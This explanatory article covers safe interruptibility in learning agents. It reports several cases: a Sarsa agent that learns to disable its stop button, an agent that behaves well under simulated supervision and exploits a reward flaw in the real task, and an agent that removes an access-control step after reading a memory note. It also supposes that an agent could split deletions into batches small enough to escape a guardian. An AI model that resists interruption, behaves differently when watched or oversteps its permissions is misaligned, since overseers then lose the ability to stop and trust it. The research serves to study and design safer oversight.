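An agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of the first two parts, some such sequence lets it learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the stronger of their two versions,

value of the best uninterrupted policy − value of the learned policy → 0

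as time goes on. Both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, and both assume no further interruptions.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard for 10 points or use a corridor for 6. On half of its trips into the yard, an operator forces it to stop, and it earns nothing. Nobody stops it in the corridor.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both store an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

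- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest estimate for any action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next)

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* is the weight on future rewards, which is 1 in this example. Entering the yard earns no immediate reward. Once there, the robot can drive on, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0.

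Suppose the estimate for entering the yard is 10, and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target. The robot enters and the operator stops it. Under Q-learning the target is still 10, because driving on is still the best action in the yard, so the estimate does not change. Under Sarsa the target is 0, because the robot actually stopped, and the estimate falls to 9. Over many trips it averages about 5. Leaving aside random exploration, the algorithms learn the following:

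| Algorithm | Estimate for yard | Estimate for corridor | Route it learns | Average points with the operator present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Yard | 5 |
| Standard Sarsa | 5 | 6 | Corridor | 6 |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 6 | Yard | 5 |

Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modification of Sarsa, calculates the target from an action the robot's own policy would choose, even if the operator forced a different one.

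Standard Sarsa earns more points, but the same calculation gives the agent a reason to disable the stop button. If disabling the button lost the agent 1 point, doing so and then crossing the yard would be worth 9, which is better than the corridor. Under Q-learning, that plan would be worse than crossing the yard with the button left on, which is valued at 10.

Because interruptions don't change what the Q-learning robot learns, it keeps entering the yard and the operator has to keep stopping it. If the yard is dangerous, the robot's designer has to include the danger in the rewards so that it learns to stay away.

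### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and suitable learning rates. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its rate of random choices gradually falls toward zero.

Interruptions can prevent that exploration. If the operator stopped the robot on every trip into the yard, the robot would never learn that driving on earns 10 points. This is why *θ*ₜ starts below 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one schedule for raising it is sufficient. With that schedule's constant set to 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit to a situation and 1% on its ten-thousandth. That would be unacceptable in an agent with access to a live database, so this kind of learning is better suited to a simulator.

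An agent that can permanently delete the database also breaks the assumption that it can always return to earlier situations. A language-model agent has far too many possible conversations to visit each one even once.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to save its work before a nightly reset. The harness should therefore save the agent's work before scheduled restarts.

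### Indifference to damage

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared several algorithms in small grid worlds. In one world, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled the off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but the environment then replaced most of its moves with random ones.

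The Q-learning agent left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the standard Sarsa agent disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. They behaved differently because Sarsa takes account of later changes to the agent's actions and Q-learning does not. To get the right behaviour in both cases, a designer must decide which changes the algorithm should treat as part of the world.

In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before the real task and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the rewards. Langlois and Everitt trained one agent with an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward overall. In all 100 training runs, this agent behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent attempted the exploit in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. The Q-learning agent earned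 much less reward, but its behaviour made the flaw obvious.

### Policies that learn to reset

Robots that learn by trial and error need resets for a more practical reason, since somebody has to put everything back between attempts. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to do this. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return to the starting condition. The reset policy also has to approve each action that the forward policy proposes. It takes over if

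*Q*_reset(*s*, *a*) < *Q*_min.

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, *Q*_reset is the estimated probability that the policy can return the agent after a given action. With the threshold *Q*_min set to 0.4, the system blocks an action that leaves an estimated 30% chance of return. This check is a learned form of runtime assurance. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

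In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the system eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. When a simulated cheetah learned to run along a cliff, the system needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. But it can't learn to avoid a danger until it has encountered something similar. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach.

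Recent results are less favourable to learned resets. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained large pre-trained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. When scheduled resets came only after every 32 tasks, adding a learned reset policy did not help. The reset task was as hard to learn as the original one, and the robot could still get stuck while practising it. A simple check after each task, which reset the scene if an object had fallen off the table or out of reach, worked much better and raised one model's success rate from 14% to 64%. It also did best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. However, the check read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, which a real robot can't do.

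Wu and colleagues also found that two models coped better with unfamiliar, overlapping objects when they had practised with a reset after every four tasks instead of after every task. One model succeeded in 64.3% of trials compared with 55.2%, and the other in 59.3% compared with 55.4%. Between resets, the robot moved the objects into untidy positions that the scheduled resets never produced. Frequent resets might similarly deprive other agents of practice at recovering from their own mistakes, but this experiment tested only simulated robots.

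Other researchers have replaced the learned reset policy with a program. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine for a real robot, including steps to detect failures and try again.

#### How much a reset should count

During training, an agent has little reason to avoid needing a reset if resets carry no penalty. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that larger reset penalties generally produced policies that needed fewer resets. Letting agents choose when to reset gave mixed results, and on a simulated humanoid task, every algorithm did considerably worse than with predefined resets.

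The time a reset takes also matters. *ReBound* (2026), which trains driving agents, discounts the value of the situation after a recovery by the time the recovery took. If that situation is worth 100 points, recovery takes ten steps, and future rewards lose 5% of their value per step, then the future value after a collision is about 60 points. Treating the collision as the end of the run would make that value 0, and treating the recovery as a single step would make it 95, so crashing would look almost harmless.

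### Training language models on interrupted runs

A reset affects a language model's weights only if developers later train on the interrupted runs. The proof for Q-learning does not cover that training, which commonly uses policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the probabilities of the model's outputs directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes both policy gradient and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes makes such algorithms safely interruptible. In one small test by Langlois and Everitt, a basic policy-gradient algorithm behaved differently from all the other algorithms tested, but they left a precise description of its behaviour to future work.

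The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides direct evidence about one kind of interruption, a limit on the length of a model's answers. At the start of the training run it describes, about 40% of answers hit the limit. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 training steps, mainly because fewer answers hit the limit, while accuracy on finished answers fell sharply. The model was at first learning to fit the limit more than to solve the problems.

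Developers disagree about how to count the answers that are cut short:

- *DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising them can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. Leaving them out of training made it more stable and improved performance.
- In the last stage of training for *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), penalising them worked better than leaving them out, by 1.2 to 2.9 points on four scores at the same length limit. It also produced shorter answers.
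- In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, many good answers were long, so leaving out the unfinished ones discarded most of the data and learning stalled. The remedy was a higher limit.

For agents that search the web, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) leaves out failed runs that ended in a server error, a timeout or too many turns, so that the model does not learn odd habits from an unreliable environment.

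A guardian's resets would raise the same choice, with the added complication that a guardian stops runs selectively. Suppose the online shop's agent can issue refunds with a bulk script or one at a time, and its developers collect 100 runs of each method. The guardian resets 40 of the bulk runs, and the other 60 succeed. It resets none of the one-at-a-time runs, of which 80 succeed and 20 fail.

| How training counts the 40 resets | Apparent success of the bulk script | Apparent success one at a time | Method that training favours |
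|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 60% | 80% | One at a time |
| Not at all | 100% (60 of 60) | 80% | Bulk script |

The first row is right if all 40 runs were going wrong, and the second is right if all 40 were false resets of runs that would have succeeded. Developers therefore need to know which resets were justified, but for some runs nobody can tell. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

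Rewards can also depend directly on interventions. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, adds a bonus for a fully correct answer if the harness did not have to force the agent to use a tool. This should teach the agent to need less intervention. If a guardian checks for signs of misbehaviour, a similar bonus might also teach an agent to hide them, as the evolution strategy did in the simulated test, though this is conjecture. Some language models have acted against interruption in tests, but this does not show that interrupted training runs were the cause.

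One proposed remedy is to train agents to be indifferent to how long a run lasts. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues did this in grid worlds where an agent could press a button to extend its run. Their agents learned to choose almost evenly between run lengths and to perform nearly as well as possible within each. However, an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths still extends half its runs.

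### When memory records a reset

Resets can also affect an agent through its memory, without any training. If a guardian leaves the shop's agent a note about its reset, the note might stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but several experiments suggest that such records can have unintended effects.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents based on small language models tend to repeat a failed tool call once the failure is in their transcript. An explicit instruction not to repeat the call did not reduce the repetition, perhaps because the instruction has to include the text of the call. A guardian that restarts such an agent might do better to remove the failed call from the transcript than to add a warning about it, though larger models may respond differently.

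Notes can also affect tasks they were never meant for. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. In a later task, an agent with that note removed an access-control step without asking, which exposed confidential files. The agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs with the note. This single example does not show how often harmless notes lead to unsafe behavior.

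Records of success can also cause problems. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents stop checking a tool's results after using it successfully. When the tool changed without notice, they reported failures as successes. With incomplete documentation, they did worse than agents with no experience of the tool. Clearing an agent's memory could therefore make it more careful, but would also discard anything useful it had learned.

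None of these experiments tested notes about a guardian's resets. An agent that reads "the guardian reset me after I deleted 500 records" might stop deleting records, or it might delete them in batches too small to trigger the guardian. Developers could find out by giving copies of an agent the same task with and without the note. Until then, it seems safer to keep the full history of resets in a log that the agent can't read and give the agent only the facts it needs to continue, such as which refunds it has already paid.
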